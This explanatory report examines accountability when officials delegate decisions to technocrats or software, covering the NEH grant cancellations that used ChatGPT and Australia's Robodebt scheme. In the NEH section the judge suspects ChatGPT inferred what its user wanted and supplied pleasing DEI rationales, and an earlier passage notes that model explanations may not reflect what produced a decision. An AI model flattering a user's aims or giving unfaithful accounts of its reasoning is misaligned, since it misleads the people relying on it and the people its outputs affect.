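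Emanuele and colleagues build their explanation on a dilemma that the political scientist Peter Mair described. Governing parties have to satisfy international institutions and markets as well as their own voters, and these demands often conflict. A party with loyal voters can risk disappointing them, but one whose voters switch easily may prefer to give up some ministries now and lose fewer votes later. The effect was strongest when volatility came from new parties appearing and old ones disappearing, at 1.18 points for each point of volatility. The researchers take this to mean that parties dilute their responsibility most when they cannot predict their rivals. It could also mean that new parties have few experienced people to appoint and have to recruit outsiders.

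The two studies disagree about the economy. In the longer data set, economic growth had no significant effect on the share of ministries held by non-party ministers, but strong presidents did make such ministers more common. The studies may disagree because the researchers counted different things. A recession could persuade parties to give up the top job without changing how many ministries usually go to outsiders. Emanuele and colleagues did find that the share held by non-party ministers was about eleven percentage points higher in countries that had agreed to a bailout with the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. Both studies link technocrats to governments under pressure, but they do not show which kind of pressure matters most.

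Neither study shows that voters accept the arrangement. In *Technocratic Cabinets and Electoral Accountability*, Berz and da Silva expect the effect to depend on which posts technocrats hold. If a few ministers are technocrats, they expect voters to hold the prime minister's party more responsible, because it is still visibly in charge. If the prime minister is a technocrat, they expect accountability to weaken. In a fully technocratic cabinet, they expect voters to look for the parties that support it, judging by each party's seats in parliament and whether it has governed before. These are predictions, but they suggest that a politician who hands over a single ministry, or a single benefits system, and stays in office may gain very little.

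### Other reasons to appoint an expert

The usual explanation for appointing technocrats is their expertise. Alexiadou and Gunaydin, in *Commitment or Expertise?*, report that Latin American presidents have relied on experts mainly to run the economy and reassure investors. They tested whether something similar explains why technocrats became finance ministers in 13 West European countries from 1980 to 2014. They define a technocrat as someone with a professional background in economics, finance or academia who has never held elected office. After 2008, the share of technocrats among finance ministers rose from 10% to 26%.

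Alexiadou and Gunaydin found that crises made prime ministers much more likely to appoint technocrats, but not more likely to appoint experts in general. Many elected politicians are also economists, so a prime minister who only wanted expertise could have chosen one of them. The researchers also compared countries where voters choose between individual candidates with countries where voters mostly choose a party, which decides who gets its seats. An economist is equally useful in both, but a politician who depends on personal votes has more to lose from cutting pensions, so a prime minister who needs cuts has more reason there to look outside parliament. During crises, prime ministers did turn to technocrats more often where votes were personal, and to senior politicians more often where parties controlled the seats. Alexiadou and Gunaydin conclude that prime ministers wanted commitment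 to unpopular reforms.

This explanation is close to blame avoidance, because technocrats can be committed to unpopular reforms partly because they don't need votes. But here the prime minister gains a minister who will carry out the policy, whether or not voters forgive her for it. Anders Borg, the Swedish finance minister from 2006 to 2014, tightened the rules for unemployment benefit and sick pay. He had worked as an economist in banking and saw himself as more an economist than a politician. He acknowledged that the reforms were "a severe blow to our support", so his background did not protect his party from voters' anger.

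A department may want software for a similar reason, because a program applies a new threshold to every claim, whereas some caseworkers would have resisted the change. An official who values this may be willing to defend the policy in parliament, in which case the software shifts power without shifting blame. A government might also automate to reassure a lender or an auditor that it takes fraud seriously, with no thought of its own voters.

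To test these explanations separately, researchers have to distinguish ministers' expertise from their lack of a party. Emanuele and colleagues counted every minister without a party, while Alexiadou and Gunaydin also required expertise. Marlier, Kaltenegger and Ennser-Jedenastik (2025), in *Technocrats, experts or outsiders?*, measure the two traits separately, using the biographies of ministers in Germany, France, Austria, the Netherlands, Finland and Switzerland. The distinction matters because a party that wants someone else to take the blame needs an outsider, and it matters less whether that person knows the subject, while a party that wants better policy needs an expert, who can be one of its own members.

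The same distinction applies to software. An official who wants accurate decisions has a reason to test the program before buying it, compare its decisions with the staff's and correct its mistakes, while one who wants distance from the decisions has no such reason and may prefer not to know how accurate they are. Houston's school district never had its teachers' scores audited. This counts against the claim that it bought the software for accuracy, but doesn't prove that it wanted someone to blame, since a careless buyer would have done the same.

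### What a technocrat can do that software cannot

A technocratic minister still holds an office, so parliament can question her. She has to explain why she chose a policy, and members can press her if the answer is poor. Parliament cannot question software in this way. Auditors can rerun a program with the threshold at 80 instead of 70 and count how many decisions change, which is often better evidence than a minister's memory. The result shows what the threshold does, but not why somebody wanted it. A language model will explain its decision if asked, but the explanation may not describe what produced the decision, and the model suffers no consequences if the explanation is false.

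A human delegate can also refuse. Even in the Zurich experiment, where delegates had to make a choice, most chose the fair split against their own interest. A risk score cannot object when 5,700 people with sound claims stand to lose six weeks' money. A language model may decline some instructions, but the official can reword the request or try another model without anyone outside the office knowing.

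A minister who loses an argument can resign, which signals to the public that something is wrong. A prime minister who wants to keep her therefore has to take her objections seriously. Albania's government gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025, but the system cannot resign in protest.

Parliament can remove a technocrat too, at least in some countries. In October 1995 the Italian Senate passed a motion of no confidence in Filippo Mancuso, the justice minister in Dini's cabinet, and he lost his post while the rest of the government stayed. Members of parliament cannot pass such a motion against a program. They can ban it or cut its budget, but they first have to know that it exists, and the minister who introduced it usually decides whether to switch it off. Removing the software also leaves that minister in office.

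These differences mean that a technocrat can create problems for the politician who appoints one. Alexiadou and Gunaydin note that prime ministers find expert ministers harder to monitor than other ministers, and that dismissing one sends a signal to voters and markets. A minister can change a threshold or replace a program without these problems, unless the law requires her to announce the change. Software therefore gives a politician more control than a human delegate does.

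AI may protect politicians from blame less well than a human delegate would. In the Zurich experiment, human delegates took most of the punishment, and players who used a die instead were punished more than those who delegated to a person. Voters cannot punish a program at an election, so angry voters have to look for a person, and only experiments on AI decisions can show how often they blame the minister. A politician who wanted only a scapegoat would probably do better to appoint an expert or hire a contractor. Software makes more sense for someone who also wants to keep control of the decision, though buying it is consistent with several innocent motives. A record showing that the minister kept the power to change the system and did not tell parliament would be better evidence of a wish to shift blame while keeping control.

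## Finding out who decided: the cancelled US humanities grants

Whether an official kept the power to change a system is a question of fact, and the evidence is usually scattered across emails, spreadsheets and several people's memories. Asking everyone "who decided?" gets poor answers, because a caseworker, a programmer and a minister can each name somebody else without lying. An investigator does better to break the decision into separate acts and ask for a name and a document for each:

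1. Who chose the tool?
2. Who wrote the prompt, or the rule the software applied?
3. Who set the criterion, meaning what the tool should look for and what would follow if it found it?
4. Who saw the output before anyone acted on it?
5. Who could change the result, and did anyone try?
6. Who signed?

The person who signs a decision should have seen the tool's output and been able to change it. Otherwise the signature shows only who agreed to sign. If the tool was a language model and the prompt's most important word was not defined, the investigator also has to ask who left it undefined.

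In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants awarded by the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds historical research, museums, archives and books. The cancellation is a good case for these questions because grantees and scholarly associations sued, and the court eventually obtained the spreadsheets, emails and sworn testimony from the people involved. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (7 May 2026), by the federal judge Colleen McMahon, uses this evidence to reconstruct the decision.

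### The process Congress laid down

Congress created the NEH in 1965. The president appoints its chair with the Senate's consent. The chair is advised by the National Council on the Humanities, which includes 26 private citizens whom the president picks for their knowledge of the field. An application goes first to panels of expert reviewers, then to the staff, who make a recommendation, then to the Council, and finally to the chair, who decides. With narrow exceptions, mainly for grants of $30,000 or less, the chair may not approve or refuse an application before hearing from the Council. The chair can reject the Council's advice, but Adam Wolfson, who has served as acting chair, testified that chairs follow it more than 90% of the time.

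Congress set fewer rules for what happens after an award. If a grantee substantially fails to do what the money was for, the chair may count that against its next application or stop it from using the NEH's name. A federal regulation also lets an agency end a grant that no longer serves the agency's priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law". Wolfson could recall "a couple" of terminations in roughly two decades at the agency, and his examples involved grantees who had broken the terms. McMahon accepts that the chair does not need the Council's advice for every step after an award. A chair might therefore have been able to end a particular grant alone, but Congress gave that power to nobody outside the agency.

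The president's orders left this arrangement in place. On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Trump told agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. On 26 February he told the head of each agency to review its grants within thirty days, in consultation with staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit he had created inside his executive office. On paper, DOGE advised and the agency head decided. The president signed both orders publicly, so the general policy was not hidden. But the orders did not specify which of the NEH's grants were about DEI, and grantees lost their money because someone decided that theirs were.

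### Keyword lists and a question to ChatGPT

Before anyone used AI, the NEH's career staff helped to apply the criterion. They rated each grant awarded since January 2021, when President Biden took office, as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection with DEI and related subjects. According to the American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026), a court filing by one of the groups that sued, staff rated a book about Black and indigenous farmers in the Midwest "high" partly because it discussed racial discrimination, and the author later lost the grant.

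On 12 March two men from DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or grant-making before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into categories he called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The same day, Cavanaugh sent the acting chair, Michael McDonald, a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants", which listed 1,295 grants with about $322 million still to pay out.

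Wolfson sent them the staff ratings the next day. Fox then went back over the grants that staff had marked as not applicable, looking for more to cancel. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the spreadsheet, with the same question each time: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual reply of less than 120 characters that began with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. He did not tell ChatGPT what DEI meant, and he admitted he was unsure how it interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

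ChatGPT's explanations were limited to 120 characters, or about twenty words, so it could not have weighed anything in them. The words "at all" in the prompt also made it easy to answer yes. ChatGPT answered yes for a study of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and for an edition of the laws of ancient Rome. It also answered yes for a project to preserve old broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans and no for one that involved veterans in West Texas.

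Most work in the humanities has something to do with culture or identity, so yes is often a defensible answer to this question. That is a simpler explanation than McMahon's, who suspects that ChatGPT inferred what Fox was looking for and supplied reasons to please him. McMahon may be right, but nobody tested this. The harm came when a person chose to treat a yes as a reason to cancel a grant.

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and merged them with the staff ratings. The cancellation lists grew to about 1,477 grants. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years were kept, most of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

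ChatGPT had less effect on that total than one might expect. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE marked as DEI and cancelled for that reason, which leaves roughly 420 on the lists without a DEI mark. About 40 grants survived, so a grant without the mark still had about a nine in ten chance of cancellation, simply because it dated from the Biden years. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the "keep" list, so a yes from ChatGPT meant cancellation, but a no gave little protection. McDonald said he understood the aim was to "start afresh", and Wolfson noticed that Fox and Cavanaugh widened the target from DEI to any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

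When Fox first ran his question through ChatGPT, it may well have added grants to the list. By the end, most of those grants would probably have been cancelled anyway, and ChatGPT's main contribution was a written reason for each. An inquiry should establish early which grants would have been cancelled without ChatGPT, because that shows how much its answers could have affected the outcome.

### A signature that somebody else typed

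On 31 March Fox asked McDonald for a plan by the next morning. He wrote that DOGE was under "pressure from the top" and added, "we'd prefer that you remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that they had received no pressure from the White House and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. If that is true, the email shows only that two junior officials found it useful to give the impression that the president's office was directing the cancellations. Investigators who read it without his testimony could mistake it for proof that the office was.

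McDonald replied on 1 April, arguing that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the rationale on the spreadsheet showed it had no DEI component. But he conceded, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" the recommendation.

Nobody had told McDonald that the rationales he was disputing came from ChatGPT. He said under oath that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him examples of the rationales from the spreadsheet, he agreed that several did not hold up. One was for a project to digitise old medical books with movable flaps, which ChatGPT had marked as DEI for "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

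The cancellation notices went out between 1 and 3 April. DOGE staff drafted them, Fox sent them from an email account outside the NEH, and someone at DOGE typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom. In the version dated 1 April, grantees read that their grant no longer served the agency's priorities and materially failed to comply with its terms. Nobody had checked whether any grantee had complied. The notice did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. Brett Bobley, the NEH's chief information officer, told one grantee afterwards that DOGE had cancelled the award and that NEH staff like him "didn't realize it was happening".

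McDonald nevertheless testified that he was "the final decider". The claim has some support, since he led the agency, took part in the review and let DOGE use his name. He also had talking points stating that the president did not like the grants. But he could not explain why particular grants had survived when similar ones had not, and Wolfson admitted that McDonald's email was "hard to reconcile" with his having made the final decision. McMahon called McDonald's name "a fig leaf" and concluded that DOGE had made the decisions.

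She is right about who chose the grants, but that does not clear McDonald. He knew by 1 April that some of the reasons were bad and that he could not change the result, yet he let DOGE send the notices in his name. By Dan Davies's test, he is accountable for the signature, which he could have refused, but not for the choice of grants.

This blame-shifting differed from that in Houston, where the school district pointed to its software when teachers complained. DOGE kept its software out of sight and used the signature of a human official, McDonald, whose role resembled that of the department chair's hand-picked committee. Yet DOGE openly took credit for the policy, announcing on social media in May 2025 that it had cancelled the grants and saved $163 million. Its staff wanted McDonald's name because the law gave DOGE no power to end an NEH grant.

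### How the facts came out

None of this was in the file the government first gave the court. In a case like this, an agency has to produce the "administrative record", which means everything its decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. The government produced 27 documents, all from the NEH. They did not show who had picked the grants to cancel or by what criteria, and they did not mention keyword searches or AI.

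On that thin record, McMahon froze the cancellations in July 2025 because the scholars were likely to win their free speech claim. But she found that they had not yet shown they were likely to win their claim that DOGE had acted without legal authority. Ten months later, with the full record, she ruled for them on that claim. Investigators who had stopped at 27 documents would probably have reported that the NEH cancelled its own grants on its acting chair's signature.

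The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the lawsuit, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, says McMahon changed her mind about the file because material was missing from it. The acting chair's own sworn statements indicated that DOGE staff had played an integral part in choosing the grants, yet the file held nothing from DOGE. It also lacked a shared spreadsheet that several agencies had used for the review and email attachments that had formed the basis for the final approvals. On 18 December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to supply the missing material, including records held by DOGE and other agencies, and four days later she overruled its objections to letting NEH officials and DOGE staff testify.

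The government handed over about 3,700 more documents in January 2026 but held back 96 as legally privileged. McMahon ordered the release of those too, partly because many were exchanges between officials who were not lawyers. In her May ruling she found that the government had not made a good-faith search and had misrepresented the first file as complete. This shows that officials initially kept ChatGPT's role from the court, for whatever reason, but not why nobody told McDonald about it in April. Fox may have been hiding it, or he may have thought it no more worth mentioning than a search engine.

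Some evidence was permanently lost because McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The scholars asked for sanctions over the loss. McMahon criticised the practice but refused, because the scholars had not proved that anyone deleted messages to keep them out of the lawsuit, and because they had won without the messages. The loss might have been decisive in an inquiry with less useful documents to rely on. It would help such an inquiry to ask on its first day which apps people used, and to request the working spreadsheet before requesting the final letter.

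The public also got to watch some of the questioning. In March 2026 the judge allowed the scholarly groups to repost videos of the DOGE staff's testimony because it concerned "public officials acting in their official capacities", according to Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Fox and Cavanaugh had to explain themselves to somebody who could press them, which is most of what Bovens means by accountability. This happened about a year after the decision to cancel the grants, and only because the people who lost money went to court.

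### The excuse

Officials did not mention ChatGPT when they cancelled the grants. The government's lawyers used it as an excuse only in court, after documents had clearly shown its role. They argued that Fox had "only used ChatGPT" to bring out context from the grant descriptions and to "inform DEI rationale". McMahon took them to mean that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any discrimination against particular viewpoints.

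The words she quotes from the government's brief are milder than that. They play down the tool's part in the decision, which is not quite the same as blaming it. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) strongly approves of the ruling but is careful to write that the court "understood" the government to be making this argument. In another filing, the government's lawyers accepted responsibility for the criterion officials used, saying they did not dispute that grants had been cancelled under an executive order for their perceived connection with DEI.

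The government's lawyers did deny that anyone had sorted grants by race, sex or religion, and for that denial they needed to separate the government's reasons from ChatGPT's. Many of ChatGPT's explanations rested only on one of these traits. It labelled one grant DEI because "The book explores a Black-led project." If such sentences were the government's own reasons, the denial would have failed. The lawyers were therefore making an excuse, but a narrower one than McMahon's summary describes.

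She answered the broad version by pointing out that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, which made ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She compared the argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and noted that judges do not accept that excuse from lawyers who file briefs with citations invented by AI.

Against the claim that ChatGPT had merely informed the reasons, she relied on what Fox did with its answers. He called them an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could point to one grant where he had read ChatGPT's explanation, disagreed with it and spared the grant. That would be weak evidence on its own, but it is much stronger alongside Fox's testimony, in which he agreed with the explanations when lawyers read them to him. ChatGPT had marked as DEI a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an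 attack on Black people in the years after the American Civil War. When asked why, Fox replied, "It's focused on a singular race." He gave a similar answer about a film on Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust. He also testified that he had done nothing to make sure ChatGPT's idea of DEI would not discriminate by race.

Once Fox had endorsed the answers, it no longer mattered much who had written them. The two defences also undercut each other, because if ChatGPT only supplied context, the officials must have classified the grants themselves.

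Using ChatGPT damaged the government's case. Ascher points out that the exchange made the officials' motive plain, and that evidence this direct is extremely rare in constitutional cases. If two officials had skimmed the same descriptions and crossed out the ones they disliked, they would have left a list of cancelled grants and no reasons. Fox's method left the question put to ChatGPT and more than a thousand written explanations, which gives some support to the view that automated decisions can be easier to examine than human ones. But nobody outside DOGE could examine these records until a court forced their release.

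### The ruling and the appeal

McMahon held that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from cancelling the same grants on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay the grants immediately, and she awarded no damages. The scholars had sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities, so neither man owes anything personally. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the groups that sued, noted in its statement on the ruling that McDonald had recently been nominated to chair the NEH, and it urged supporters to contact their representatives about the nomination (ACLS 2026).

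The government appealed to the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, on 6 July 2026. On 5 August McMahon set aside 2.5% of the grant money, rather than the 15% requested, in case the scholars' lawyers later win a fee from it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing on 27 August, with no decision on the appeal.

The government could win that appeal without changing the account of who decided. It argued before McMahon that disputes over cancelled grants are contract disputes, which belong in a specialised court in Washington. The Supreme Court had sided with versions of that argument in two emergency orders in 2025. McMahon held that those orders did not cover constitutional claims, but an appeals court could disagree. It would then overturn her judgment because her court could not hear the case, but the emails, the prompt and the testimony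 would still show that Fox and Cavanaugh chose which grants to cancel.

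## Checking the legal basis and who was warned: Australia's Robodebt

Once investigators know who made a decision, they have to find out whether the law allowed it and whether anybody had warned the people in charge. In the humanities case, a judge ruled after a year of litigation that DOGE had no power to cancel the grants. In Australia, government lawyers pointed out the legal problem with a welfare scheme before it began, but the government kept it going for more than four years.

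Robodebt was the popular name for that scheme, which from 2015 to 2019 used software to demand repayment of supposed overpayments. The software applied a fixed rule and did not use AI. Australians still compare newer systems to it, including the tool that assesses older people's need for care. The evidence is unusually full because two inquiries questioned the officials who wrote the emails. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the first, a Royal Commission, which is a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. It reported in July 2023. Kylie Kilgour, a deputy commissioner at the country's anti-corruption body, then investigated six of the people involved and published her findings in March 2026.

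### How the false debts arose

Australian law sets benefits for each fortnight according to what the person earned or received in it, but the tax office holds income totals for the year. Kilgour's National Anti-Corruption Commission report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), describes how the scheme dealt with this mismatch. The software divided a person's yearly income from employment equally among the 26 fortnights and compared each share with what the person had reported. If the share was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported. Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

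Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Suppose also that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100.

| Each fortnight | First half (13 fortnights) | Second half (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Real income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
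| Benefit she received | None | $600 |
| Benefit due on her real income | None | $600 |
| Benefit due on her averaged income | None | $150 |

The software calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of the last thirteen fortnights and bills her $5,850, although she owes nothing. The tax record and the arithmetic are correct, but the calculation wrongly treats her income as if she had earned it evenly. For someone who had earned $1,000 every fortnight and reported none of it, the same calculation would find a real debt. A gap between averaged and reported income is a good reason to look into a case, but it does not prove a debt.

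Jason Ryman, who helped design the scheme, proposed in early 2015 to spread the income only over the employment dates that the employer had given the tax office. Accurate dates would have protected the woman in the example, but not a casual worker who stayed on one employer's books all year and had shifts in only half of it.

Officials had averaged people's income for more than thirty years, but only as a last resort, after a compliance officer had asked the person and the employer for details and still could not work out the fortnightly figures. This took a lot of staff time, and the department could review about 30,000 of the roughly 260,000 mismatches the records produced for one tax year. Under Robodebt, the software averaged the income of anyone who did not respond, without an officer first contacting the employer. People now had to find their own payslips, some from as far back as 2010.

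### Which question the lawyers were asked

It isn't enough to establish that a department took legal advice. An investigator needs the exact question, the answer, the list of people who received it, and what they did next. Two departments were involved in Robodebt. The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and wanted the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the legislation. Before Cabinet approved the scheme, officials put or drafted these questions:

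| When | Who asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Social Services | Can a debt rest on averaged income? | That may not be consistent with the legislation |
| Early January 2015 | Human Services | Can we deal with people online, and apply the result automatically if they don't respond? | Advice that did not consider whether averaging was lawful |
| 22 January 2015 | Human Services (drafted, then held back) | Does anything prevent us from applying averaged income? | None |
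| Early March 2015 | Social Services | What new legislation would the redrafted proposal need? | At least some amendments |
| Early March 2015 | Budget officials | Does the government have the power to spend this money? | Yes, the constitutional risk is low |

Human Services could truthfully have said that it had legal advice and that the government's solicitors had found no need for legislation, but neither statement would have answered the objection. A member of Ryman's team drafted the right question, but Ryman told her to hold it because he thought they were "very safe". The day before, he had asked two colleagues, "Hand on heart time – any exposure?", and one had replied that she didn't think so.

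Kilgour accepts, as Holmes did, that Ryman honestly thought the scheme lawful. Ryman saw no difference in principle between averaging income after a search for payslips and averaging it when somebody failed to reply. Kilgour also concludes that Ryman's branch was profoundly ignorant of social security law, which was a good reason to consult a lawyer. Honestly believing a scheme is lawful can clear a person of deceit, but holding back a question about its legality is still evidence of negligence.

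### From the first warning to Cabinet

Social Services staff found the flaw in a week, concluding on 7 November 2014 that the method "does not accord with legislation" and that they could not see how anyone would defend such a debt in a tribunal. The formal legal advice in December was a single, more cautious sentence. Nobody sent the conclusion or the advice to Human Services before Christmas. Two Social Services officials told Kilgour that when they first heard the idea, they thought it was laughable, or so bad that they wanted to swear, but neither said so to Human Services at the time. Meanwhile, Human Services drafted a proposal and stated in its checklist that the department had assessed the legal risk and that the proposal needed no legislation. Kilgour found no evidence that any Human Services lawyer had seen the draft.

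Mark Withnell, the Human Services general manager responsible for the proposal, and his superior, Malisa Golightly, received the warning in writing on 20 January 2015. Two days later Withnell cut the references to averaging and new legislation from the description of the scheme in a draft brief for ministers. Officials restored the point about legislation at Social Services' request. So the brief that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed on 20 February included Social Services' view that the law would have to change. It did not mention averaging by name, but Holmes thought its wording made the method clear enough.

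Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, testified that Golightly then told her Morrison wanted to go ahead without legislation. Morrison denied saying this, and no official who gave evidence to Kilgour had heard it from him. The only trace of the idea from that month is a note by Marise Payne, the minister for human services, of a call with Golightly on 2 February, which includes the question of what they could do without having to legislate. Kilgour does not settle where the idea came from. Avoiding legislation would have mattered to anyone who wanted the scheme, because a minister would have had to explain averaging to parliament to get a new law. Social Services staff also doubted that a new law could cover past years, the years the savings were expected to come from.

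On 27 February Withnell told two Social Services officials, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride, that the revised proposal would not use averaging. He then had his staff delete the sentence saying that the department would distribute income equally over the period of employment. In its place they wrote that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income or calculated overpayments. They also noted on the checklist that no legislation was needed.

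The proposal still covered reviews of 866,857 people. At 30,000 reviews a year, the old method would have taken almost 29 years. Officials had rewritten the description but left the numbers unchanged, so anyone who compared the two drafts could have worked out that averaging was still in the plan. Kilgour believes that the finance department must have understood this. She also finds that by late March Kimber and McBride knew that the scheme involved averaging and had come to believe it was lawful. As late as 5 March, Kimber had asked Human Services to add a warning about legislation. Human Services acknowledged his email but left the warning out.

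Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee, which decides on budget measures, approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. The submission did not mention averaging or the legal objection.

### What the Ombudsman was told

In late 2015 and again in 2016, Kimber raised with Wilson whether Social Services should warn the minister that the scheme might need legislation. By late 2016 Human Services was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, and the press was reporting that many were wrong. In January 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, opened an inquiry and later asked Social Services for any legal advice it held on averaging.

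Wilson left the 2014 advice out of the first reply. When the Ombudsman asked again, the department sent it with a new legal opinion. Holmes found that this opinion was wrong and resulted from pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. Kilgour found that Wilson knew three claims in the covering explanation were misleading: that Human Services had revised its use of averaging after the objections of 2015, that Social Services had therefore dropped its view that the law had to change, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The instructions given to the lawyer for the 2014 advice would have disproved the last claim, but the department did not send them.

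Kilgour accepts that Wilson had believed the assurance that averaging was gone and only later discovered that Human Services was using it. Wilson could have told the Ombudsman this, and it would have embarrassed Human Services more than her. But she would also have had to explain why she had not acted on the discovery.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. An investigator who found this conclusion later might reasonably have taken it as independent confirmation, but it rested on what the departments had chosen to send the Ombudsman. The government's first file in the humanities case could have misled a reader in the same way.

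Human Services also kept outside criticism of the scheme from the public. It hired and paid the consulting firm PwC to review the scheme, but never took delivery of the final report, which was largely finished. Kilgour concludes that Golightly probably told the firm not to deliver it, for fear that it would leak or be released under freedom of information law. The minister had already seen the same criticisms in a confidential presentation.

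### Doubts at the top in 2018

Renée Leon became head of Human Services in October 2017, and in 2018 she raised the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino. Holmes found that Musolino had held back advice in 2017 because she thought senior executives would not want it. Holmes also found that Musolino dishonestly overstated to Leon the case for averaging, citing a principle of law she knew did not exist. Kilgour looked at the same events and found no corrupt conduct by Musolino.

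Whichever view is right, Leon did what a new head of department should do, and the scheme continued. It stopped only after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the legislation. A Social Services lawyer had written much the same thing almost five years earlier.

### The scale

The scheme recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). One of them, Felicity de Somerville, had $11,500 taken from her bank account overnight in 2017 even though she had agreed to a payment plan. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the scheme has been linked to several suicides.

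After a class action, the government agreed in November 2020 to repay $751 million and pay $112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's timeline. About half the victims would have received less than $100 from that settlement on top of their own money, according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). The victims' lawyers appealed in 2024 with new claims based on the Royal Commission's findings, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved this second settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists a further $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for administration. The agency expects to make the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and from mid-2028 to make those that need individual assessment.

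SBS reports that the victims' law firm, Gordon Legal, puts total redress at more than $2.4 billion. If this consists of both settlements plus all the debts the government refunded or cancelled, the government demanded roughly $1.8 billion in debts, more than twice what it collected.

### Two findings of corruption and no prosecutions

Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government accepted all 56 of her recommendations, at least in principle, and law reform followed. In a sealed chapter she referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which at first declined to investigate. The commission's inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A retired High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the decision. Kilgour's team then questioned all six and 33 other witnesses in private.

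Kilgour found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services in 2015, and Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. She cleared Morrison, Musolino, Catherine Halbert of Social Services, and Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services until 2017. The submission misdescribed the scheme to Cabinet, but she was not satisfied that Withnell meant to mislead ministers, because Ryman and a colleague may have convinced him by then that no legislation was needed.

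Kilgour wrote that she would have considered both cases suitable for prosecutors if there had been enough admissible evidence. Withnell had admitted to her that he always knew the scheme involved averaging and that he had written the amendments to conceal it. Wilson had made comparable admissions. But prosecutors cannot use what people tell the National Anti-Corruption Commission against them in a criminal trial, and without those admissions a jury could reasonably have doubted what either man knew. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that witnesses before such a body get this protection in return for losing others, including the right not to incriminate themselves. This helped the public learn more about what happened but made a trial unlikely.

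### The minister

Holmes and Kilgour disagreed most about Morrison. In February he signed a brief stating that the law would have to change, but the submission he took to Cabinet in March stated that it would not. Holmes thought Morrison should have asked why, and that by not asking he allowed Cabinet to be misled. The Cabinet Handbook makes ministers fully responsible for the accuracy of their submissions.

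Kilgour answered that departments often change their views while they develop a proposal, and that ministers treat the final submission as a guarantee that officials have resolved their differences. Morrison was not a lawyer, and this was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks and worked mainly from the finance department's summaries. Kilgour accepted Morrison's evidence that he saw no relevant inconsistency.

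Holmes believed that if Morrison had asked, Wilson would have told him that Human Services had apparently abandoned averaging. Kilgour supposes that Wilson would have consulted Kimber, and that Morrison would have heard that Social Services now understood better how the scheme complied with the law. This is hard to reconcile with her own finding that Wilson at the time believed averaging was gone, while Kimber knew it was not. A question from the minister would have given the two of them a reason to compare what they knew, so it might well have exposed the problem, even if Morrison was not dishonest in not asking.

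Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the report as clearing him of misleading Cabinet. The report does clear him of dishonesty, and Kilgour also rejects Holmes's view that he should have noticed. But Kilgour separates personal honesty from the convention that ministers answer to Cabinet and parliament for their department's failures, even when they are not at fault. Under that convention, Morrison remained politically responsible for the scheme.

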